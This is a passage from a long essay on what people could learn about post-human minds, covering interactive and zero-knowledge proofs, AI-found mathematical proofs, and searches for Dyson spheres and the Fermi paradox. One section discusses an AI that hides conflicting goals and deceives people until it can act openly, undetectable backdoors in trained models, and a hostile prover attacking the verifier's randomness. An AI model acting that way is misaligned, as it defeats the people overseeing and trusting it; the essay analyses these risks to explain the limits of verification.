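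According to relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason to think that no mind will ever send faster-than-light signals. In 1982 two groups of physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Ordinary people can therefore discover new limits on post-humans by working out the consequences of theories they already have.

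Some limits come from computer science. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a very large circuit from a short description of it. A few pages can describe a circuit with more components than Earth has atoms. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case of this problem efficiently. Nielsen believed they had proved the same for quantum computers, but in 1998 that was only a very plausible conjecture.

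Limits on measurement also restrict what a mind can foresee. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates how collisions change the small difference between two balls that start in almost the same place. If each collision made the difference ten times larger, an error the width of an atom would grow to a centimetre after eight collisions. A mind that could measure the starting position a thousand times more precisely could predict only three more collisions.

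Vinge had once suggested, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

These are the safest predictions outsiders can make, because they hold whatever post-humans want and however clever they are. But they rule out few of the things outsiders might fear. Post-humans could take Earth apart without travelling faster than light. They might never need to solve the hardest cases of Succinct Circuit Value. And a mind that can't predict a pinball's path for long can still control it with the flippers or by rebuilding the table. Post-human politics and economics would matter more to outsiders than these limits, but Nielsen wasn't sure that anybody could say much about them.

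### Reasons and experiences

The commenters of 1998 disagreed partly because they wanted to know different things. Finney and Bostrom mostly wanted to predict what post-humans would bring about, while Hanson and Sullivan asked whether people could understand how post-humans think. Bostrom noted that outsiders might predict much of what a post-human did and still be unable to imagine its life. In that sense, he agreed, outsiders might be like goldfish.

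Explaining an action afterwards is often easier than predicting it. Once Deep Blue has moved, an expert can study that move alone and may find out why it was good. Post-humans could also explain their own actions, though outsiders would need a way to check the explanations. But some reasons may be too long to be useful. Suppose a mind chose a policy because it did best in most of a billion detailed simulations. Outsiders could understand that summary without learning why the policy worked.

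Post-humans might not know their own reasons either. People recognise a friend's face instantly but can't say how. If the self-aware part of a superhuman were about the size of a human mind, as Vinge came to think possible, its decisions might depend on intuitions it couldn't explain. We might then find its experience easier to imagine than its reasoning.

If a more capable mind's experience were very different from ours, outsiders couldn't know what it was like, just as Paul's would-be vampires can't know what being a vampire is like until they become one. But outsiders might still be able to predict what the mind does. People can predict that a bat will leave its cave at dusk without knowing what it is like to find insects by echo.

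| What outsiders might know | What they would need | How secure the knowledge is |
|---|---|---|
| What a mind can't do | Correct physics and mathematics | Very secure, but it excludes few of the things they might fear |
| What result it will bring about | Its goal, and evidence that it can reach that goal against any opposition | Secure in chess; much less so elsewhere, where the goal is uncertain and side effects matter |
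| What it will seek along the way | Evidence that it pursues goals consistently and has no values that hold it back | A reasonable first guess, strongest when great power is within its reach |
| Exactly what it will do next | Equal ability, or time to repeat its calculations | Poor, except in very simple situations |
| Why it did something | Concepts they can learn, enough time, and a way of checking explanations | Good for some actions, perhaps impossible for others |
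| What its experience is like | A mind similar enough to theirs | Probably the least secure, unless its self-aware part is much like a human's |

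## What could be learned from messages and results

A post-human that was willing to talk could tell outsiders far more than they could work out alone. They might hope to learn whether a statement is true, why it is true, and what the sender wants, but learning one of these doesn't mean learning the others. For example, a student who checks a sum on a calculator becomes sure of the answer without learning why it is right or anything about the company that made the calculator.

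### Checking a sender you don't trust

Some answers are easy to check however hard they were to find. If a post-human sends you two factors of a thousand-digit number, you can check them by multiplying, whether or not you trust the sender. Other true statements have no obvious short answer to send. For these, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof in 1985. A prover, who may have unlimited computing power and may be lying, answers questions from a verifier, who has limited time but can toss coins. An honest prover will very probably convince the verifier of a true statement, and no prover is likely to convince the verifier of a false one. *The QMA Singularity*, a blog post about a quantum version, calls the usual thresholds for these probabilities, two-thirds and one-third, conventions, because repetition can push them as close to one and zero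 as you like.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if you can renumber the points of one to get the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no renumbering turns one into the other. That is obvious with six points. With thirty points there are more than 10^32 renumberings, too many to try. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the right renumbering. To show that they are not, it can use a method that Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found:

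1. You secretly toss a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. You renumber its points at random and send the prover the result.
3. The prover has to name the graph you started from.

If the graphs really are different, the scrambled one matches only one of them, so a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the other. The prover can then only guess, however intelligent it is, and it survives each round with a probability of one half. It survives twenty rounds with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. (Software can compare most large graphs quickly, so the method matters more than the example.)

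The coin has to stay secret. A prover that could see it, or predict your random-number generator, would pass every round with a false claim. You also need a computer that the prover hasn't tampered with. A far cleverer prover would probably attack these weak points, since being clever wouldn't help it guess a secret coin flip.

### How far checking can reach

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by four other computer scientists, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check by interactive proof in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A post-human could convince you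 that a position was winning even if it had far too many lines of play for you to examine.

The method turns logic into algebra. For the formula "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values for the four combinations of x and y therefore gives the number of solutions, which is 3. A lying prover might claim that the number is 4.

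You ask the prover to add up the expression over both values of y and leave x free. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The liar needs values that add up to 4, so it might send 2x + 1. You then pick a random x between 0 and 100, even though the original sum only uses 0 and 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the liar's value at that x is almost certainly wrong. If you pick 7, the liar's formula gives 15 and the correct one gives 8. You then do the same with y. No variables are left, so you can calculate the expression yourself and catch the lie.

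The liar escapes with a probability of at most 2 in 101, and picking from a larger range reduces it. A hundred variables give more than 10^30 combinations to add up, but you still need only a hundred rounds. Longer formulas produce curves instead of straight lines, which can cross more than once, but only a limited number of times.

Shamir's theorem doesn't make the prover's work easier, and some problems in PSPACE may take even a post-human longer than the age of the universe to solve. The verifier also has to be able to write the problem down in full. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a result on this point by Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser, about an imaginary black box that you can question but can't look inside. Interactive proofs can't establish every true statement of the form "no input ever produces a 1" about this box. However many inputs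 you test, the exception may be one you didn't try. "This mind will never deceive you" is a similar statement about a mind that you can question but not inspect.

Facts about nature need a different kind of check, which is experiment. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that an AI system could invent seven theories of quantum gravity without establishing which one fits our universe (post reproduced in Planet Musings, 2026). If post-humans suggested an experiment, outsiders who could carry it out themselves would not have to take the result on trust.

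### Being sure and learning nothing else

In the same 1985 paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff described zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a statement is true and reveal nothing more. Suppose a post-human knows how to renumber one huge graph to get another and wants to keep the renumbering secret. It scrambles the first graph at random and sends you the result. You toss a coin to pick one of the two original graphs, then ask it to show how that graph matches the scrambled one. If it knows the secret, it can always answer. If no such renumbering exists, the scrambled graph matches at most one of the originals, so the post-human fails at least half the time, and twenty rounds again leave a liar at most about one chance in a million.

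You have seen only a series of random renumberings. You could have made the same series yourself by choosing a graph first and then scrambling it. Zero knowledge means that anything you can work out after the conversation, you could have worked out about as easily without it.

That example needs no unproved assumptions. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson extended the idea to every statement with a reasonably short, checkable proof, but they had to assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The prover uses these functions to seal its answers in digital envelopes, and opens only the ones you ask for. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and the codes people rely on may be weaker than they look. Aaronson (2026) says in *Podcast about the Topic* that he had heard AI companies were discreetly investigating whether their latest internal models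 could break important cryptographic systems.

For outsiders, it matters whether the prover or the reader could exploit a broken code. In one version of the scheme, even an infinitely powerful prover can't change what is in an envelope after sealing it. Breaking the code would let a reader open the envelope early and learn the prover's secret, but it wouldn't help a post-human prover fool us. However, a prover with enough computing power could forge many of the compact zero-knowledge proofs in practical use, so outsiders should not accept those from a post-human.

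Computer-checkable proofs are also short enough in principle for this method. Post-humans could convince us that a famous conjecture has a proof of at most ten million lines without showing us any of it.

### Interpreting work that other minds have done

Ted Chiang imagined scientists in roughly this position in "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a 2000 story in *Nature*. The story is an editorial in a scientific journal that last received original research 25 years earlier. "Metahumans" now make the discoveries and share them through a digital brain-to-brain link that ordinary people can't use. Human scientists interpret whatever metahumans publish in human language, take metahuman devices apart to find the principles behind them, and try to detect from a distance what metahuman laboratories are doing.

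The outlook in Chiang's editorial is fairly cheerful. Nobody in the story lacks anything, and metahumans don't threaten anyone. Human interpreters might also notice uses that metahumans had overlooked, such as a treatment that let adults raise their own intelligence gradually. People outside the singularity could then use what they learned from metahuman work to join the metahumans.

Strassler expects something similar in physics, and isn't sure that experts will have anything to do in the long run except interpret AI results for other people. Mathematicians began doing this work in 2026. One of the best-documented cases is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a 2008 problem about quantum computers.

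PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the problem with a dial controlled by switches, each set to 0 or 1. In one example, the dial shows 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, so flipping switch 4 moves the reading by 0.5 and flipping switch 3 moves it by 0.1. The influence of a switch is the square of this movement, averaged over all settings of the switches. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if each term involves at most d switches, the reading always lies between 0 and 1, and its variance is v, then some switch has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, no matter how many switches there are.

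The probability that a quantum computer answers yes depends on its data. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one remaining, until no bit matters much. So for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, ran a non-public Anthropic model inside its own research system and had a complete proof on the third day. The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal argument. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), a person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the same as the published conjecture. If you didn't trust the sender of a proof, you would worry about this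 step, because the sender could prove something that only resembled what you had asked.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because Lean had checked it and human experts had gone through it, and he no longer counted himself an expert on his own conjecture.

Those experts included four researchers from MIT and Stanford who had proved a special case in August. PSI shared the proof with them, and they had an exposition ready the day after the announcement. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), organises the argument into four main steps and connects each one to earlier mathematics. It gives weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. The researchers used Anthropic's public models to prepare it, so AI helped to explain the proof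 as well as to find it.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was harder to follow. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation is intractable. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with 371 other results, when hardly anyone had understood any of them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working on the conjecture since about 2009, called the central construction "alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She spent weeks on it with colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and by the end of October was giving talks explaining it.

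Both cases support Damien Sullivan's view that people can understand a stronger mind's discoveries if they have enough time. But both were favourable cases, because PSI's proof builds on ideas people had already published and the experts had spent years on the same problems. An expert might recognise much less in the work of a mind that had developed its own mathematics for the equivalent of centuries.

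Specialists already have little time to explain new results. If each of OpenAI's 372 results took five specialists a month to explain, the whole set would take 155 person-years. Strassler fears that tens of thousands of such papers a month would bring the mathematical sciences to a halt.

### When a solved problem teaches little

Checking proofs used to be slow as well. Referees spent years studying Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and still couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). On a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the time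 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected that answers are not the main purpose of the subject. Their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems made good landmarks because solving one was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other people then studied and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. If a machine solves a problem and nobody studies and simplifies the ideas behind it, mathematics gains very little.

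According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao thinks people who work slowly towards a proof become experts, map the area around it and record instructive dead ends. A Lean file may leave all of this out. Physics World reports a related worry from the writer Bessis, that people can't always read the proofs that Lean can verify.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This would be a serious practical problem even for outsiders who could question a perfectly truthful post-human. They could ask only about things they already had concepts for, so they might be unable to ask the question whose answer would help them most.

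Aaronson accepts that understanding matters but rejects the demand that companies leave open problems alone. He thinks people can understand any result they care about enough, with AI to guide them, and the expositions by Moshkovitz and by Blanc and colleagues suggest he is right. But he warns that explaining a machine's proof can be thankless work. Outsiders might therefore fail to understand post-human discoveries that were well within their ability, because nobody had enough reason to try.

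### Why messages reveal little about motives

Suppose you think a post-human is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and it sends you a warm and sensible message. A friendly one would do this 99% of the time, and a hostile one that knew what you hoped to hear might do it 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, your estimate that it is friendly should rise from 50% to only 51%. The better the sender can predict its readers, the closer the 99% and 95% figures get, and the less the message should change your estimate.

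Actions are better evidence of friendliness if they would put a hostile sender at a disadvantage. If 60% of friendly post-humans would give you control of their power supply and only 2% of hostile ones would, receiving control should raise your estimate that the sender is friendly from 50% to 97%. But a hostile sender could safely give you control if it had another power supply that you didn't know about.

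A sender can also mislead people without making a false statement. If a new medicine had cured 40 patients and harmed 60, the sender could give flawless evidence of the 40 cures and not mention the 60 harmed. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how buyers can sometimes defeat this kind of selection. If buyers know that a seller could prove the quality of the goods, they can treat silence as a sign of the worst quality, and every seller with better goods will then disclose their quality. Outsiders could likewise ask for the result of every trial and treat a refusal as bad news. But they would have to know which trials had taken place, and they might not know about much of what post-humans did.

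Even an honest sender must choose what to leave out when it reduces an enormous calculation to one page, and a reader who can't follow the full version can't tell whether the summary is fair or slanted. Human interpreters might help, but the sender may choose them too. In October 2026 Anthropic offered Virginia Williams and Josh Alman compensation to write up new algorithms that depended on an idea from one of its models. Aaronson saw advantages in giving readers a digested version, but he noted that the arrangement let a private company pick the AI's emissaries. Post-humans could pick interpreters who already admired them.

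A long record of honest messages would be reassuring, though less so if the sender could plan far ahead. Aaronson published a student's summary of an essay by Yudkowsky that describes an AI system that knows its goals conflict with ours and deceives people until it is safe to act openly. Until then, it could tell the truth about nearly everything without revealing those goals.

Useful gifts raise the same problem, because a post-human device could work perfectly for years and still contain a hidden back door. Goldwasser and three colleagues later proved that someone who trains a machine-learning model for you can hide a back door in it, so that a slight change to an input changes the output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test that relies on querying the model will find it. In some simple cases people can remove such a back door without detecting it, but nobody knows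 how to do this for machines in general.

Perhaps a post-human could show outsiders its program and prove that the program would never cut off Earth's sunlight. This would be much stronger than a promise. Outsiders would still have to state "never cut off Earth's sunlight" precisely enough for a formal proof, and the program would have to describe the physical world correctly. Outsiders would also have to check that the program they saw was the one running, which would require access to the machine.

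### Claims that no proof could settle

Suppose your sister uploads, and years later somebody writes to you claiming to be her. If she had a secret key, the sender could prove they had it without revealing it, using a zero-knowledge proof, which would rule out most impostors. But every copy of her would have the same key, and so would the original if she had survived the scan. In Chalmers's example, BioDave, the original, and DigiDave, the upload, could both pass any test based on what Dave knew, so the test could not settle which of them was Dave.

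Claims about experience have a similar gap. A post-human might prove that the upload's program behaves exactly like a detailed model of your sister's brain. To conclude that the upload is conscious, you would also have to assume that anything that behaves this way is conscious, and many people who refuse uploading reject that assumption. If the upload said she felt wonderful, that would not settle the question for them, just as the relatives with partly artificial brains could not settle it for Chalmers's doubters.

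Outsiders could partly check a claim about welfare. If post-humans said that people on a reserved Earth were better off than before, outsiders could count how many children died and how many people went hungry. They would still have to decide how much a longer and safer life was worth if it left them with no influence over the future, and no theorem could settle that. A post-human might be wiser about it than any of us, but it would have to persuade us by argument, and if it could predict its readers well enough, it might be just as persuasive when it was wrong.

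## What a finished transition would look like from a distance

Post-humans might send no messages. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people can shut themselves inside stasis fields, where no time passes until the field bursts. Those who come out after a certain date in the twenty-third century find an Earth without people. The clues fit both an alien attack and humanity having passed through a singularity.

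The survivors went into stasis at different times. The "low-techs" have roughly the technology of the late twenty-first century. The "high-techs" left later, when progress was so much faster that even those who left at slightly different dates have very different equipment. Because the high-techs saw more of the acceleration, a detective investigating a murder also asks them why they think everyone vanished. But all of them left before the end. You would expect a steep acceleration before a singularity, but it would also have given people more powerful weapons.

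Della Lu, one of the high-techs, has spent most of her 9,000 years exploring the galaxy alone. She found that intelligent life is extremely rare, and that two civilisations had vanished long ago, much as humanity did. This makes a purely local accident less likely, but singularities, wars or a travelling attacker could have emptied all three worlds.

### Telling transcendence from extinction

Suppose you arrive on this empty Earth and think transcendence and extinction are equally likely. You find the cities abandoned but mostly intact. You judge the probability of finding them this way to be 0.4 if people had transcended and 0.3 if something had killed them. (The numbers in this example are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the probability of transcendence rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 57%.

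Ten independent traces of this strength would raise the probability to 95%, but ten abandoned cities are not independent, because the same cause probably emptied them all.

A better trace would be very unlikely under one of the explanations. Mass graves might have a probability of 0.3 under extinction and 0.01 under transcendence, so finding them would make extinction 97% likely. Diaries in which people say goodbye and describe preparing to upload might have a probability of 0.2 under transcendence and 0.01 under extinction, which would make transcendence 95% likely. That last 0.01 could be too low, though, if the uploading failed and killed everyone who tried it.

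The best evidence disappears over time. If you start out thinking extinction is 50% likely, and a search soon after the event would have a 30% chance of finding graves if it had happened, then finding none lowers the probability to 41%. In the novel, two of the high-techs spend 50 million years gathering survivors. After that long, you would hardly expect to find graves even if there had been an extinction, so finding none would barely change the probability.

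The two explanations, a singularity and human extinction, would both be true if machines went through the transition without humans and then killed everyone. Factories still running on the Moon would show that something had survived, but not that any human had become part of it.

### Heat that has to go somewhere

Observers around another star might notice how much energy post-humans used. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, point out that a civilisation in a steady state has to get rid of energy as fast as it collects it. The energy most naturally leaves as heat, in the form of mid-infrared radiation. Greater intelligence could let post-humans do more with each joule, but they would still have to release that energy.

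The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that astronomers look for this heat. He imagined a civilisation surrounding its star with collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. Suppose a shell of radius r absorbs a star's whole output P and radiates it from its outer surface. Its temperature T settles at the point where the outgoing heat matches the incoming light:

P = 4πr²σT⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. The Sun produces about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth is 150 million kilometres away from it. A shell at that distance would settle near 394 kelvin, or 121°C, and glow most strongly at a wavelength of around 7 micrometres, more than ten times that of visible light. An outside observer would no longer see the Sun in visible light, but the shell would give off the same power in the infrared.

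The builders could make the shell harder to find by making it larger and cooler. A shell with a radius 62 times Earth's distance from the Sun would be at 50 kelvin and glow mostly at 58 micrometres, which many searches would miss. But it would need nearly 4,000 times the surface area of a shell at Earth's distance, and it would still radiate the same total power. The builders could also send the heat out in a narrow beam, so that only observers in its path would see it.

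### Searches of galaxies and stars

Most of the recent searches use data from WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths in 2010. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked at about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. They reasoned that reaching another star is probably much easier than enclosing one. Humanity's most distant probes have travelled about one part in a few thousand of the distance to the nearest star, but surrounding the Sun would take about 10¹⁷ times the area of all our solar panels. A civilisation able to build a Dyson sphere might therefore already have spread through its galaxy.

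No galaxy in the survey was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 had emissions consistent with more than half. Dust is the likely cause in those 50, since it also absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat. One of them is Arp 220, a well-known pair of merging galaxies. Five other unusually red objects were effectively new to science.

If the survey would certainly have detected any civilisation above the 85% threshold, finding none in 100,000 galaxies makes it unlikely that more than about one galaxy in 33,000 has such a civilisation. A civilisation that used 10% of its galaxy's starlight could easily have gone undetected among the dust.

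Within our galaxy, astronomers can look for shells around individual stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues' *Project Hephaistos* (2024) searched for partial shells that absorb at least a tenth of a star's light and have temperatures between 100 and 700 kelvin. A star with such a shell would look slightly too faint in visible light and much too bright in the mid-infrared. The search began with all suitable stars within about 1,000 light years and removed those that failed any test.

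| Test | Stars left |
|---|---:|
| Within about 1,000 light years and in all three star catalogues | about 5,000,000 |
| Detected by WISE at 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness close to that of a model star with a partial shell | 11,243 |
| Outside dust clouds, according to an image classifier | 5,732 |
| No signs of youth, variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Clear enough signal at both infrared wavelengths | 368 |
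| No visible problem when people inspected the images | 7 |

Of the 361 stars rejected in the last step, 328 had light from another object mixed into their infrared images. WISE's 22-micrometre images are blurred over about 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy can easily look like part of a nearby star. The seven remaining stars, labelled A to G, were all red dwarfs, which are small and cool.

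### The galaxies behind the candidates

Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G (*Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, 2024). Red dwarfs seldom give off steady radio emission that we can detect, but galaxies with active black holes often do. The three astronomers suggested that very dusty galaxies of this kind, which are faint in visible light and bright in the infrared, could explain all seven candidates. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025), they confirmed that the source near G was an active black hole more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

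The strongest evidence came from the James Webb Space Telescope, whose images are much sharper than those from WISE. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used it to observe D and E and saw a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. Spectra showed that both galaxies are billions of light years away. At 15 micrometres, D's star supplies only about 2% of the light. A shell at the temperature Suazo and colleagues had inferred would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small to appear as a separate object.

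Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked older images of the remaining six candidates and three newer ones, H, I and J. They found strong evidence of a background galaxy near B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only D and I showed no obvious sign of one. The Webb images then revealed a galaxy beside D, so the lack of any sign near I is only weak evidence that no galaxy is there. By July 2026, no candidate had turned out to be a Dyson sphere.

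Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to affect only a minority of their candidates. About 12 stars in a million should have a galaxy of the relevant kind within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both of the longer wavelengths, which gives between two and three cases. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy added its light. The same rate gives about 60 cases among all five million stars, which they consider too high because other tests would have removed many of the galaxies.

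Any search for something very rare has this problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one star in a hundred million had a shell, and one in a million had a galaxy positioned so that the star appeared to have a shell. A sample of five million stars would include 0.05 shells and five misleading galaxies on average, so a candidate picked at random from the two groups would have about a 1% chance of being a shell.

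The first real detection could also mislead people about what usually happens. Centauri Dreams' *new uses for the eschaton* (2025) describes the astronomer David Kipping's argument that civilisations may be like stars in this respect. We can see exploding stars at enormous distances although they are rare, but we need a telescope to see the nearest star to the Sun. Similarly, the first civilisation astronomers find might be an unstable one near its end, using energy at a rate it can't sustain, while stable ones go unnoticed.

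### If those who cross usually expand

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that spread at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Benford was right to expect that a civilisation that had gone through a singularity would still be unable to travel faster than light, but it wouldn't need to. The Fermi paradox is that aliens have had plenty of time to reach us, yet we see no sign of them.

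Bostrom sharpened the paradox in his 1998 comment. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonisation that would spread in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If he was right, and other civilisations often reach this stage, some of them should be visible.

The faster a wave travels, the less warning we would have before it arrived. If a wave set out from 1,000 light years away at half the speed of light, we could see it 1,000 years before it reached us. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have about ten years' notice. Not seeing a wave is therefore weak evidence against very fast ones.

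The fact that no wave of colonists has reached Earth in the past four billion years is weaker evidence than it might seem, because if colonists had arrived and used up the planet, nobody would be here to notice. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) warn about this kind of bias in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, since people can only observe a universe compatible with their existence.

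Not every civilisation may want to expand. According to Centauri Dreams, Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues calculated that 30 billion people with a high standard of living would use much less energy than the sunlight that falls on their planet. Such a civilisation would have little need for other stars and would be hard to see. This explains the silence only if nearly every civilisation makes the same choice. Sandberg and colleagues note that a single unusual civilisation, or an unusual group within one, is enough to undermine this kind of explanation.

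### If they are too strange or too brief to notice

Vinge suggested that other civilisations might be so strange that we could not interact with them even if they were all around us. *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* (Vinn, 2026) similarly argues that a mind with perfect memory, boundless perception and no fear of death would not need technology, so it might never build anything we would recognise.

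Taken this broadly, the suggestion can't be tested, because it is compatible with anything astronomers might see. A narrower version can be tested, because surveys like those of Griffith and Suazo can look for any civilisation, however strange, that runs on starlight and releases the energy as heat. The null results count against strange civilisations that use a great deal of energy, but not against those that use little.

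In a 2025 paper described in Koberlein's *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*, the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that technology may change so quickly that our present instruments could detect another civilisation for only a decade or two. If a thousand civilisations had each been detectable for 20 years at random times in the past billion years, the chance that any of their signals was reaching us in a given year would be about one in 50,000. In his abstract in *SETI & Technosignatures*, Garrett therefore recommends looking for lasting, large-scale traces, such as waste heat, as well as radio signals.

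### If they turn inward

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that advanced civilisations always move into "inner space" instead of expanding, using ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they end up in something like a black hole. He thinks this process is as predictable as an embryo's development. In *The goodness of the universe* (2021), he still says it may be the fate of advanced intelligence everywhere.

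One prediction of the hypothesis is that each civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop when it enters its singularity. But they would also stop if everyone died. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII* explains that a dead civilisation's broadcasts keep travelling outwards in a shell, which is one light year thick for each year it was broadcasting. Listeners hear the signals while the shell passes them, and then nothing. Signals would also fade if people switched to cables. As with the intact cities, the loss of signals is similarly likely under several explanations.

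A signal that didn't stop would be more informative. If most people stayed behind, as Benford expected, they would presumably go on using radio after the others had gone. Smart's prediction allows no exceptions, and he considers civilisations that resist to be very rare developmental failures. A civilisation that had been broadcasting for a million years would therefore be a serious problem for his prediction.

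Smart also predicts that living planets are far rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, where the older civilisations have already left. Finding such a ring would be better evidence than a signal that stops, because a civilisation can die out without all other life on its planet dying too. But exploding stars are more common towards the centre of the galaxy and might produce a similar pattern by killing life. To look for this ring, astronomers would have to find living planets over large parts of the galaxy, which they can't do yet.

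### If they are waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that the oldest civilisations might be asleep, which they call aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so erasing takes less energy when it is colder. A computer can avoid most erasure by making its steps reversible, but it still has to erase information to correct errors.

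Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin. As the universe expands, its temperature should fall to around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years and then stay there. One joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would take control of its region, leave machines to guard it, and wait for space to cool.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that there is no need to wait. An engine running between a tank of hot water and a tank of cold water can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold tank instead of into space. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the tanks are from equilibrium, not on the temperature of space. The universe is full of things at different temperatures, so civilisations can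 start work now without losing anything later.

Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such difference. Until then, a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would have a reason to spread as far as it could instead of sleeping. If Bennett and colleagues are right about this, the silence is harder to explain. They admit that their model treats space as an infinite store for heat, and that the finite size of space might undermine both sides' arguments.

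Some kinds of aestivation can be tested. Sleepers who wanted to save dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of a galaxy's mass, would try to prevent galaxies from colliding. Moving one galaxy aside over a billion years could take the power of 500 trillion Suns, and nobody has seen anything like that. But sleepers who cared only about ordinary matter in their own galaxy could leave most things alone. They could even let the stars keep shining, since a typical star loses less than a tenth of 1% of its mass as light. That loss is small if the sleepers can later turn the rest of the mass into energy, but enormous if they can only use fusion.

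Sleepers might also forbid younger civilisations from sending out self-replicating probes. If humanity built such probes and something stopped them, the hypothesis would be much more plausible.

### If they destroyed themselves, or never existed

In his 1998 reply to Brin, Vinge wrote that intelligence "as a self-lethal adaptation" would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity does. He gave no reason, but the obvious one is that a dead civilisation stays quiet automatically, whereas post-humans would all have to avoid doing anything visible for billions of years.

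Self-destruction explains the silence only if nothing capable of expanding survives it. If machines kill their makers and then expand, as Bostrom would expect, they are as visible as their makers would have been. The silence is therefore some evidence against many civilisations dying in this way. It fits better with nuclear war, engineered diseases or machines that break down soon after their makers die.

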